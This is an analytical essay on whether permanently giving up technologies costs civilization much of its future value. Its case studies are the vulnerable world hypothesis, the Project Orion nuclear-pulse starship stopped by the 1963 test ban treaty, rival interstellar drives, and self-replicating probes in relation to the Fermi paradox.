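Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the planner weighs consumption against safety correctly. They also show that if safety measures instead improve on a fixed schedule, speeding up technology can reduce a fair chance of survival to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes another failure, in which AI systems with fixed goals take charge before anyone notices that growth is raising the risk, so nobody pays for safety measures.

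The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument *Summary* reports, objected that a 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of risk, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version ties risk to technology, which answers his objection as stated. But it still assumes that β is greater than α, so enough spending can always offset the danger of new inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that without this assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

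### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Some inventions might be so dangerous that no amount of spending could offset the harm. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

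Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A black ball could also give states a strong reason to strike first, or tempt billions of people to do small harms that add up to a disaster. Or it could be an experiment that destroys civilization by accident, after everyone involved has sensibly agreed to run it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), expecting that under present institutions people will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that let a small group do catastrophic damage. Some of these might be dominant, meaning that almost no defence would work against them. The evidence for this is mostly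 analogy. Before physicists understood chain reactions, a bomb made by bringing together two inert lumps of metal would have seemed impossible.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives limited support to a complete halt. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Civilization could recover from either and still have nearly all of its future.

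The need for enforcement weakens the case further. Authorities would have to find and stop inventive work everywhere on Earth, indefinitely. Authorities with that much power would already have gone a long way towards leaving the semi-anarchic condition, and could use the same power to stop people from misusing new inventions. They would still be exposed to accidents and to dominant recipes for ruin, but if they could tell which lines of research led to these, they could close only those lines. Bostrom considers a general halt unrealistic and favours selective restraint, for example on laser enrichment of uranium, which would make nuclear power slightly cheaper and bomb material easier to produce. The hypothesis supports stopping everything only if dangerous inventions cannot be foreseen at all, and even then, because r is so small, only if catastrophe is almost certain.

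### Whether civilization needs to reach maturity

Bostrom calls a general halt a catastrophe because it would keep civilization from reaching technological maturity. His 2013 paper argues that mature technology would let people gather far more matter and energy by settling space, and create more value with each unit. Ord's definition leads to a similar conclusion. A civilization also needs advanced technology to survive, because one that can neither deflect disasters nor move away will eventually die with its planet.

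These are strong reasons against giving up all further progress, but they don't show that civilization needs every capability that physics allows. A civilization that masters everything except how to make one particular pathogen has lost nothing that anyone would want. A strict reading of the definition would make it permanently immature, but Bostrom requires only capabilities close to the maximum, so it probably qualifies as mature. A civilization without self-replicating machines is a harder case, because judging whether it has stagnated requires first working out its retained share, which already answers the question.

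Most of the value may also arrive well before technological maturity. *Existential risk is badly named* observes that people who speak of humanity's desirable future development usually mean reaching that maturity. But Bostrom's 10^23 biological humans need only a way to reach other stars and live there. By that count, a civilization that stopped inventing once it could do this would keep nearly all the value, while one that stopped just before would keep one part in 10^13.

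### Near-certain extinction as a break-even point

With r at 10^-13, a research programme can score better than a halt under the formula even if it has a 99.9999999 percent chance of killing everyone. The remaining one-in-a-billion chance of 10^30 lives is worth 10^21 lives in expectation, which is 10,000 times the 10^17 lives that a halt would yield at most. The billions of people the programme would almost certainly kill hardly affect the result.

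Many readers will be more confident that nobody should run this programme than they are in the premises that support it, which gives them a reason to doubt those premises. Doubts about the facts are not enough to escape the conclusion. If a surviving civilization had only a 1 percent chance of ever settling the supercluster, r would rise from 10^-13 to just 10^-11. To bring the break-even probability down to 50 percent, the chance of settlement would have to be about two in ten trillion. The mistake is more likely to be in an ethical premise, either that the value of lives adds up without limit or that a tiny chance of an enormous gain deserves its full mathematical weight. Several ethical views reject one or the other.

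Some of the absurdity, however, comes from assuming that the halt lasts forever. A ban on all invention would have to hold for thousands of generations, and one failure could restart progress. If there were an even chance that people would someday safely resume progress, the break-even probability would be about 50 percent, and even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's premises could not defend the research programme.

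## Project Orion, a starship drive stopped by treaty

Giving up a single technology may cause almost no loss if another can do the same job. The nearest thing to a real example in starflight is Project Orion, a spacecraft that would have been propelled by a long series of nuclear explosions. The United States paid for research on it from 1958 to 1965, then dropped it, partly because a treaty had banned nuclear explosions in space.

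### How the drive worked

A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its mass ratio (its mass with fuel divided by its mass without). Because of the logarithm, a faster exhaust helps far more than extra fuel. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) puts the maximum exhaust speed of chemical rockets at about 4.5 km/s. At that exhaust speed, a rocket that was 99 percent fuel would gain about 21 km/s and take some 60,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

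According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), fission fuel holds about six million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical fuel. That energy is hard to turn into a fast exhaust, because a reactor that heats gas has to stay cool enough not to melt. This limited the exhaust speed of American test engines in the 1960s to about 10 km/s. Orion's designers avoided this limit by putting the nuclear reaction outside the ship.

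The ship would throw a small bomb behind it, packaged with propellant. At a set distance the bomb would explode and turn the package into a cloud of plasma. Part of the cloud would hit the pusher plate, a thick metal disc at the rear of the ship. Contact would last a millisecond or less, too short for much heat to enter the metal. The plate would jerk forward, and shock absorbers would spread the jolt into a smoother push on the rest of the ship, then return the plate to its place for the next bomb.

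Schmidt, Bonometti and Morton (2000), in *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion*, describe evidence that a plate could survive a nuclear blast. In a test at Eniwetok in the Pacific, physicists hung two graphite-coated steel spheres ten metres from a 10-kiloton bomb and later found them kilometres away, missing only a few thousandths of an inch of graphite. In November 1959 the Orion team flew a small model about 100 metres on six charges of chemical explosive, which showed that flight by repeated blasts could be stable. *Prospects of nuclear propulsion for space physics* (2010) says that controlling a long series of nuclear explosions is probably impossible even in the very distant future. That seems too strong given those tests, but the drive remains unproven because nobody ever tried bombs, plate and shock absorbers together.

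### From Sputnik to cancellation

Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described a bomb-propelled vehicle in 1955. Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer, made it a serious project at General Atomic in San Diego in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellites. Freeman Dyson joined him for a year. They planned a ship of about 10,000 tonnes that would take off from the ground carrying 2,000 bombs, and their motto was "Mars by 1965, Saturn by 1970."

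Orion never found a sponsor committed to its purpose of exploring the planets. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid at first but dropped the project within two years. The Air Force took over, but by law it could run only military projects, so its officers had to invent military uses for the ship. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara saw through these and refused to let the project grow. In 1963 NASA paid for a small study of a lighter version that Saturn rockets could lift into orbit and that could take eight astronauts to Mars and back in 125 days. The Air Force then said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA declined in December 1964, and Orion ended the next month, after its sponsors had spent $10 million or $11 million.

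In August 1963, American, British and Soviet ministers signed the *Partial Test Ban Treaty*. Article I forbids any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, which covers Orion's engine as well as its test flights. Schmidt and colleagues think a demonstrably peaceful programme might still have won an exemption. The treaty has no procedure for exemptions, only for amendments, which need a majority of all parties, including all three original ones. *External Pulsed Plasma Propulsion And its Potential for the Near Future*, another paper by the same NASA engineers, Bonometti, Morton and Schmidt, suggests that existing law may allow small peaceful explosions in space, but nothing in the 1963 treaty supports this.

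Dyson (1965), in *Death of a Project*, blamed four groups for Orion's end. The Defense Department saw Orion as another Air Force extravagance. NASA's leaders feared public failures, and any official who thought of Orion pictured a shipload of bombs wiping out half of Florida. Most of the treaty's promoters had never heard of the project, and they shared "a total unconcern for the welfare of Project Orion". Scientists thought propulsion was a job for engineers and preferred to spend money on instruments. Dyson granted that all four groups had good motives, but he wrote that politics had never before in modern times stopped "a major expansion of human technology". He allowed that it may be wise to delay radical advances until humanity is better organized to cope with them, but said the people who had worked on Orion could not share that view.

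Other accounts give the treaty a smaller part. In *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists*, the historian Patrick McCray (2015) lists it alongside the Air Force's dwindling interest. Schmidt and colleagues add that the ship's size made full-scale tests expensive, that a rival nuclear engine was further along, and that no planned mission needed so much power. The project continued for 17 months after the signing, so the treaty alone did not end it. But the treaty made the next step, a nuclear test flight, illegal, which gave a reluctant sponsor a good reason to stop paying.

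### Dyson's two starships

Orion's designers were aiming for the planets, but in 1968 Dyson asked in *Interstellar Transport* whether hydrogen bombs could take people to the stars. Fusing pure deuterium (heavy hydrogen) converts 0.6 percent of its mass into energy. If all that energy went into moving the debris, it would fly out at about 30,000 km/s, a tenth of the speed of light. Bombs of the time yielded at least a megaton per tonne, enough for about 3,000 km/s. Because debris flies off in several directions, the effective exhaust speed is a quarter to a half of these figures.

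Dyson's cautious design absorbs the heat of each bomb in a copper bowl 20 km across and a millimetre thick, which needs 100 seconds to cool between explosions. His optimistic design is compact, with a surface that boils away slightly at each blast. The strength of its shock absorbers limits it to about 30 metres per second of added speed per bomb. One explosion every three seconds would give the crew normal gravity for ten days.

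| | Cautious ship | Optimistic ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass when loaded | 40 million tonnes | 400,000 tonnes |
| Number of bombs | 30 million | 300,000 |
| Total change in speed | 1,000 km/s | 10,000 km/s |
| Time spent accelerating | 100 years | 10 days |
| Cruise to Alpha Centauri, without stopping | 1,300 years | 130 years |
| Same trip, with bombs kept for braking | 2,600 years | 260 years |
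| Fuel cost, as a share of yearly US output in 1968 | all of it | a tenth |

The last two travel times are longer than the ones people usually quote. Dyson's speeds count slowing down as well as speeding up, so a ship that stops can cruise at only half those speeds.

The optimistic ship would also need more powerful bombs than most retellings suggest. Centauri Dreams' *Project Orion* (2016) describes one-megaton bombs weighing a tonne each. But at 10,000 km/s, the empty 100,000-tonne ship would have 1.2 million megatons of kinetic energy, so each bomb would have to supply at least four megatons. If the effective exhaust speed is at most half the debris speed, as Dyson assumed, each bomb would have to supply around 20.

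Erosion of the plate's surface is another problem. Schmidt and colleagues estimate that a bare plate wears away too fast if debris hits it at more than 100 to 200 km/s, which limits the exhaust speed to roughly 100 km/s. A ship with that exhaust speed and the same proportion of fuel as Dyson's ships would take more than 9,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri. A magnetic field might protect the plate from faster debris, but Dyson assumed an ideal surface. The cautious ship avoids this problem by spreading the blast over an enormous area, but its trip would take a millennium or more.

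Dyson did not expect anyone to build either ship soon. He estimated that if the economy kept growing by 4 percent a year, the cost would become tolerable in about 200 years, and he predicted that the first ships would leave then. On that schedule, there would be no starships today even without the treaty.

### The other drives

Fusion rockets are the most direct replacement. In the 1970s the British Interplanetary Society designed Daedalus, an uncrewed ship of over 50,000 tonnes that would carry 450 tonnes past Barnard's Star, six light years away, at 12.3 percent of the speed of light. Its engine would ignite 250 fuel pellets a second for four years, each releasing 170 billion joules. The best shot so far at the National Ignition Facility in California, in April 2025, produced 8.6 million joules, about four times the energy the lasers delivered to the target (Lawrence Livermore National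 Laboratory, 2026). Daedalus would need 20,000 times as much from each pellet, and the facility fires only one or two shots a day.

Daedalus might also break the treaty. Each pellet would explode with the force of about 40 tonnes of TNT, and the treaty neither defines a nuclear explosion nor sets a minimum size. Drives that release nuclear energy steadily don't have this problem. Bailer-Jones describes a rocket whose reactor burns fuel in dust-sized grains and lets the fragments of split atoms escape as exhaust at 1.7 percent of the speed of light. In a rather optimistic scenario, it could reach Proxima Centauri, the closest star in the Alpha Centauri system, in about a thousand years, a travel time comparable to that of Dyson's cautious ship.

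Laser sails need no engine on board because a distant laser pushes them. Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, planned to use a 100-gigawatt beam to push sails of about a gram to 20 percent of the speed of light. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that laser power costs about $100 per watt and would have to fall to between one and five cents. That would cut the cost of the whole beam from about $10 trillion to a few billion dollars. The design requires 100 million small lasers working in step, according to Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), but researchers have so far combined only tens of them in the laboratory.

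The magazine describes the plan as abandoned. James Benford, who led the sail team, disagrees. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), he writes that the backers paused the project in 2024 after it had found credible solutions to the main problems. But he rates those solutions at only the second of the nine levels engineers use for a technology's readiness and says they still need experiments, so nobody is close to launching, whether the project was paused or abandoned.

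Dyson himself came to prefer drives of this kind, such as laser and microwave beams and launchers that push a craft along with a stream of pellets. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight Goes Mainstream* (2012) quotes him as writing, "History has passed Orion by." Fixed launchers could become very powerful if a civilization built a Dyson swarm (a large number of solar collectors around its star) to power them, but for now the launchers exist only on paper.

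| Drive | Speed, as a share of light speed | Time to Alpha Centauri, without stopping | Present state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orion, optimistic ship | 3.3% | 130 years | No nuclear test flight; work ended in 1965 |
| Fission-fragment rocket | about 0.4% | about 1,000 years | Design study |
| Fusion pulse rocket (Daedalus) | 12.3% | about 36 years | Pellet energy 20,000 times too low |
| Laser sail (Starshot) | 20% | about 22 years | Concept and laboratory work |

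A gram-sized sail is fast, but it can't brake or carry settlers or heavy machinery, so it can't replace Orion for missions that require these things. A heavy fusion rocket can, particularly if it can brake without fuel. Bailer-Jones explains that a superconducting loop tens or hundreds of kilometres across could slow a ship by dragging on the charged particles between the stars. Such a loop would weigh tonnes, but a large rocket could carry it.

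### Whether the retained share is close to 1

Over the whole future, the best drive civilization ever builds matters much more than the first. If fusion rockets or fixed launchers eventually work, they will be faster than Orion, and the treaty will have caused at most a delay. At Ord's rate of loss, even a thousand-year delay would leave the retained share at 0.9999998.

The value of r would be much lower if no other drive could ever carry heavy cargo to the stars. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of that, a 50 percent chance that an Orion starship would have worked, and a 10 percent chance that the ban would last forever even if nothing else could do the job. Together these give a 0.25 percent chance of losing nearly everything, so r is about 0.9975 and the break-even probability is about 0.25 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they seem to overstate Orion's importance. Daedalus relies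 on known physics, and any party can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A civilization that had failed with every other drive would have a strong reason to withdraw.

Orion's own danger could well exceed 0.25 percent. One ship of the optimistic design would carry over a million megatons of explosive, far more than all the world's arsenals have ever held, and a government able to build that many bombs could also use them on Earth. The replacements are dangerous too, since a 100-gigawatt laser is also a potential weapon.

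A better argument for Orion concerns survival in the meantime. Dyson thought interstellar colonies would insure humanity against any catastrophe in the solar system. Suppose losing Orion delayed the first independent colony by a century, and civilization faced a 1 percent risk during that century of a catastrophe the colony would have survived. The delay would then reduce the future's expected value by 1 percent, four times the figure above. This would matter a great deal if Orion were the quickest way to the stars, but on Dyson's own schedule its ships would leave around 2170, and a fusion rocket or another drive may be ready by then.

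The case is weak evidence about permanent bans because this one has lasted only about sixty years. Even if starships would otherwise have left in 1965, the delay would have lost about one part in 80 million of the reachable galaxies. Giving up Orion was also reversible. The Air Force declassified the basic technical facts in 1964, and NASA engineers were proposing new versions in 2000. No government has badly wanted a starship during the ban, so its survival is little evidence of whether a ban on something more tempting would hold. Orion was also one of several engines, so its high retained share is a poor guide to technologies that may have no substitute.

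## Self-replicating probes and the settlement of the reachable universe

An engine like Orion's could carry a ship to another star, but billions of galaxies are within reach, and a large one has a hundred billion stars or more. Sending each star its own settlers and factories would take far too many resources. Von Neumann probes, the self-copying spacecraft that Joy thought people would one day need, would take far fewer.

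In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), two researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the idea into a plan for settling the whole reachable universe. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform. Bacteria copy themselves, so under the first assumption people should be able to make things that do the same, perhaps by reprogramming living cells.

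### From one square kilometre to billions of galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with capturing the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, using a Dyson swarm made from the planet Mercury. Construction begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of their power launches rock into space, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Automated factories take five years to turn half of the rock into thin mirrors and other collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

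At the one-third efficiency Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun supplies about 3 billion watts. A tenth of that power can lift about 33 kilograms of rock a second. In five years, that is enough material for some 670 square kilometres of new collectors. By this rough calculation, six rounds of such growth are enough to surround the Sun. In their fuller calculation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

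The probe's payload is a replicator, which could be small. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, yet it grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, to allow for an AI system and manipulator arms. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, based on a probe that the researcher Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

Fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, would fire the probes, which would then need fuel only for stopping. Even that is a lot of fuel. The change in speed a rocket can achieve is

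Δv = c × tanh(s × ln(m₀/m₁)),

where c is the speed of light, s is the exhaust speed as a share of c, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. A fission rocket has an s of about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, it must start braking with about a million times the mass of its payload, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of over 30 tonnes. The table gives the figures for each type of rocket. The launch times assume that all the swarm's power goes into the launches.

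| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Probe mass with a 30-gram replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 1.16 × 10^8 | 7.62 × 10^8 | 4.13 × 10^9 | 4.13 × 10^9 |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicators | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
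| Launch time, 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

Probes without rockets would rely on cosmic expansion to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. The extra probes are insurance against dust. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. (The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.)

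On arrival, each replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself, builds a new Dyson swarm and launches probes at the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators are then enough to get from the Sun to nearly every reachable star.

Several of these steps depend on self-replication, though not all of them do.

| Step | What self-replication contributes |
| --- | --- |
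| Taking Mercury apart | Mining machinery that multiplies along with the power supply; the first square kilometre of panels alone would take about 200 trillion years |
| Building the Dyson swarm | Enough factories to turn half a planet into collectors |
| Launching and coasting | Nothing |
| Slowing down | Nothing directly, though a lighter payload needs less fuel |
| Settling the first star in a galaxy | An entire industry grown from a payload of 30 grams to 500 tonnes |
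| Reaching that galaxy's other stars | Probes for billions of further destinations |

Replication could also extend the range of slow probes. Cosmic expansion gradually reduces a coasting probe's speed relative to the galaxies around it. If probes travelling at half the speed of light stopped along the way to build new probes and launch them at full speed, they could get roughly twice as far, based on Ord's figure for the reachable radius, and reach about eight times as many galaxies.

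### How fragile the plan is

Armstrong and Sandberg think the assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust are the weakest parts of the design. Halving the efficiency of the fission rocket would make each probe about 300 times heavier, but the launch time would rise only from half an hour to about six days.

Dust could do more damage. They warn that if large grains were ten times as common as they assume, travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, would become problematic. By their formula, the extra dust would mainly affect the fastest probes. The number of these needed to get one safely to the farthest galaxies would rise from about 30 to about 700 trillion. For slower probes, the number would rise from under two to at most about a thousand, which would stretch the launches to weeks or months. That much dust might therefore put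 the most distant galaxies out of reach, but hundreds of millions of others would remain within reach.

Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 938 years for the fission version of the probe with a 500-tonne replicator is based only on energy. Each probe would weigh nearly 600 million tonnes, mostly nuclear fuel, and the fleet would need roughly 40,000 times as much uranium as they expect Mercury to contain, a problem they do not discuss. A civilization whose only replicators were this heavy would have to use another fuel or magnetic braking.

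### Closure and the designs of 1980

The plan fails if no machine can build a working copy of itself from raw materials. Engineers have studied this in terms of closure, the fraction of its own parts that a system can make without outside supplies. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon (*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, 1982; summarized in Freitas and Zachary, 1981). In their design, a 100-tonne "seed" lands and its robots melt the soil into a paved floor, put up a roof of solar cells and start digging. One section of the factory extracts chemical elements from the soil, another makes parts, and a third assembles them into machines.

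After a year of setting up, the seed would make its own mass in new machinery every year. If all the new machines helped to build more, output could pass 4 billion tonnes a year within 18 years, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports an estimate that a non-replicating plant of the same mass that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of them.

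A self-replicating system is fully closed if it can handle all the materials, supply all the energy and control all the processes needed to copy itself. Designers find gaps by listing every part and asking which machine makes it. If none does, they add one, but the new machine has parts of its own. The list eventually ends if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part; otherwise it goes on forever and the system can never close.

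Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil the factory would need to process for its elements. Using only 18 elements, it would need 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. With the 84 elements American industry used, it would need nearly 3,000. In either case, the first 14 kilograms or less would supply over 90 percent of the material. Since most of the processing would be for the last few percent, they suggested importing this remainder from Earth as "vitamins". Likely candidates were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

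A self-replicating system on the Moon could sensibly import the parts it can't make, known as vitamins, but imports are impractical in another galaxy. If a system can make a fraction C of its own mass (its closure) and carries m tonnes of vitamins, it can build at most m/(1 − C) tonnes of machinery. With 96 percent closure, 100 tonnes of vitamins would support only 2,500 tonnes of machinery. An intergalactic replicator must therefore be able to make everything that it needs in large amounts, including the parts that are difficult to make.

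*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the interstellar design behind the 500-tonne figure. A 443-tonne seed lands on a moon of a giant planet and grows into a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years. The factory then takes another 500 years to build a new starship and collect its fuel from the planet's atmosphere. The fuelled ship weighs 10.7 million tonnes.

Armstrong and Sandberg call the assumptions of this design extraordinarily conservative and treat its mass as a reasonable upper bound, but Freitas called it a preliminary sketch, not a set of blueprints. It assumes a tenfold improvement in space and manufacturing technology. The only system known to have full closure is the world's industrial economy, which includes millions of workers. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, so a working seed might have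 to be far heavier than 500 tonnes.

### Ellery's motors and Marinko's furnaces

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University, thinks the remaining problems are nearly solved. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he argues that every robot is a set of electric motors controlled by electronics, so a system that could print both from asteroid material could build any robot, including the ones that do the mining and printing.

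Ellery's group has 3D-printed a prototype motor, except for its coils, and the motor still needs some assembly by hand. For the electronics, Ellery would use vacuum tubes, the glass devices that early computers used as switches, instead of microchips. The tubes need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. At the time of the paper, the group had not printed any tubes, so "imminent" seems optimistic.

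In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Peter Marinko (2026) accepts that physics allows such probes but thinks their advocates have skipped the hardest part. He doubts that anyone has worked out how to turn raw rock into finished precision parts without an industrial civilization to help.

His first doubt is about the ore, because mines on Earth concentrate useful minerals using gravity, water and air, none of which an asteroid offers in useful amounts. Readers replied that some asteroids are already mostly nickel and iron, and that a spinning machine can provide artificial gravity. Ellery also describes a process that uses carbon monoxide at temperatures below 200 °C to turn iron, nickel or cobalt into a compound that is easy to separate. These are good answers for common metals, but weaker ones for rare metals such as the tungsten in Ellery's vacuum tubes. By Freitas's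 figures, a replicator would have to process about 7,000 tonnes of average asteroid rock for each kilogram of tungsten.

Furnaces are harder because the lining has to withstand great heat, and making it requires another furnace. Marinko knows of no study that traces this loop through every step of an actual industrial process. Ellery's scheme would produce many metals in molten salt at 900 to 1,000 °C without melting them, which makes the problem easier but doesn't remove it. One reader said a friend who had researched furnace linings for use in space thought the problem would take a decade or two to solve.

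Marinko also points to the "vitamins" in the old studies, the parts a replicator could not make for itself, above all semiconductors. A modern chip factory needs tens of thousands of specialized inputs, and even ordinary wire insulation usually comes from the petrochemical industry. (He attributes the figure of 90 to 96 percent closure to the NASA study, but Freitas and Zachary took it from earlier work on factories that did not replicate.) For insulation, Ellery would use glass, ceramics and silicone, and readers noted that many asteroids contain carbon compounds. Vacuum tubes would remove the need for a chip factory, but they are bulky, and Ellery expects the probe to plan and learn without help from home. Nobody has shown that a computer made of tubes could do that at a practical size.

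Marinko's last objection is that machines wear out. Radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change, and the repair equipment ages too. The longest-running evidence comes from the Voyager spacecraft, which have operated for about fifty years. At half the speed of light, a probe would take about five million years to reach even Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Readers suggested packing probes in ice to block radiation, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can repair itself. Wear may be the most serious threat to intergalactic travel, but it affects any spacecraft, so it does little to show how much a civilization would lose by giving up self-replicating ones.

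Wear inside the factory is easier to manage. Freitas allowed for it by adding 154,000 tonnes of repair shops and spare parts to the 346,000-tonne factory. That estimate assumes the factory can make all its own spares, so the problem of closure arises again.

The most general reply, which several readers gave, is that self-replicating systems already exist and cover the Earth. A bacterium builds all its own parts, including the machinery that makes them, and weighs less than a trillionth of a gram. Self-replication is therefore possible in principle and doesn't require a huge factory. But living things have an easier task than a probe. They grow in water, at mild temperatures, often on nutrients made by other organisms, and none of them has to build rockets or solar collectors.

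An engineered organism might do the early stages of the work and then build more conventional machines. People could also be part of the replicating system. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a starship with human couples and an onboard factory would count as a von Neumann probe, though it would weigh thousands of tonnes. Between bacteria and industrial civilization, then, there are replicators at both ends of the scale, and the open question is whether anything in between can do the job. (Atomically precise manufacturing might make very small ones possible.)

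Even a million-year delay would put very few galaxies out of reach, so whether Ellery or Marinko is right about the next few decades hardly affects the long-run value of the future. Marinko's objections would have to hold forever to change the result much.

### What the empty sky shows

If self-replicating probes are possible, another civilization might already have sent them. This possibility raises a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilizations. The astronomer Michael Hart argued in 1975 that intelligent aliens would have reached Earth by now if they existed. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument by replacing Hart's colonists with self-replicating machines, as *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) recounts.

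Ellery calculates that if each probe makes two more and keeps replicating, probes could spread across the whole Milky Way in 24 generations, or about a million years. Armstrong and Sandberg extend the Fermi paradox to other galaxies. They calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago.

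*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument to the whole universe. Its model has three inputs: how often a galaxy produces a wave of spreading technology, how fast the wave travels, and when the first waves could have begun. In the model, new observers can no longer arise in a galaxy once a wave reaches it.

Let X be the average number of waves that could have reached a given galaxy by now. Assuming that waves start independently, the chance that none has reached it is e^(−X), so the share of galaxies already filled is

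f = 1 − e^(−X).

X depends strongly on time and speed. The volume a wave fills grows with the cube of the distance it has travelled, and more waves start as time passes, so if space were not expanding, X would be proportional to the cube of the waves' speed and the fourth power of the time available. Expansion slows the spread, so Kipping calculates X numerically.

| Speed of the wave | Earliest start, after the Big Bang | Waves needed to fill half the universe by now |
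| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

The later start allows 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form and another 4.5 billion, the age of the Earth, for a technological species to evolve. The earlier start assumes that the first planets formed almost at once. Filling 99.9 percent of the universe takes only ten times as many waves as filling half, because X rises from 0.69 to 6.9. So unless waves are extraordinarily rare, they should have filled almost all of the universe by now.

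This shows that successful launches are rare, but not why, because the rate in Kipping's model combines the number of civilizations with the chance that each one builds a working probe and lets it spread. The rate would be the same whether a million galaxies held one civilization that succeeded or a million civilizations of which only one did. The calculation also cannot settle an objection from a reader of *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), a Centauri Dreams article about the paper, that nobody knows whether a real machine could survive the journey and keep copying itself accurately.

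Explanations based on motive require every civilization to behave alike. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in their reply to Tipler that a single probe with unchecked growth could convert the Galaxy's entire mass into copies of itself within two million years, so any species clever enough to build one would see the danger and refrain. In effect, they suggested that every civilization gives up self-replicating probes. On Kipping's figures, this would have to hold with almost no exceptions among the civilizations of a million galaxies.

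Ellery doubts that fear would stop everyone, because the machines are so useful and engineers could limit the danger. They could store the probe's program in memory it cannot rewrite, use error-correcting codes to prevent mutations, and cap the number of generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations between the Sun and the farthest stars, which leaves few chances for copying errors to build up.

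A technical barrier would explain the empty sky more easily than a shared motive would. Armstrong and Sandberg object that any such limit would have to apply to every technology that any species invents. But the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, so if closure is impossible for a machine small enough to launch, it is impossible for every species. Our failure to find probes is therefore some evidence for Marinko's side. Suppose someone starts out 80 percent confident that replicating probes are feasible, and thinks that if they are, there is a 50 percent chance of finding no sign of them. If an empty sky is certain when probes are impossible, that person's confidence should fall to 67 percent.

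Even this modest drop may be too large. If spreading probes stop new observers from arising, then people can exist only in places the probes have not reached, whether or not probes are feasible. Kipping acknowledges that under the self-sampling assumption, a common way of reasoning about this, human existence is little evidence of how full the universe is. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, which favours universes with more observers, his model gives the most weight to a universe about 63 percent full, which has many civilizations but still leaves room for new ones. If that were right, we would lose more by waiting than Ord's figures suggest, since galaxies could be lost to other civilizations as well as to cosmic expansion.

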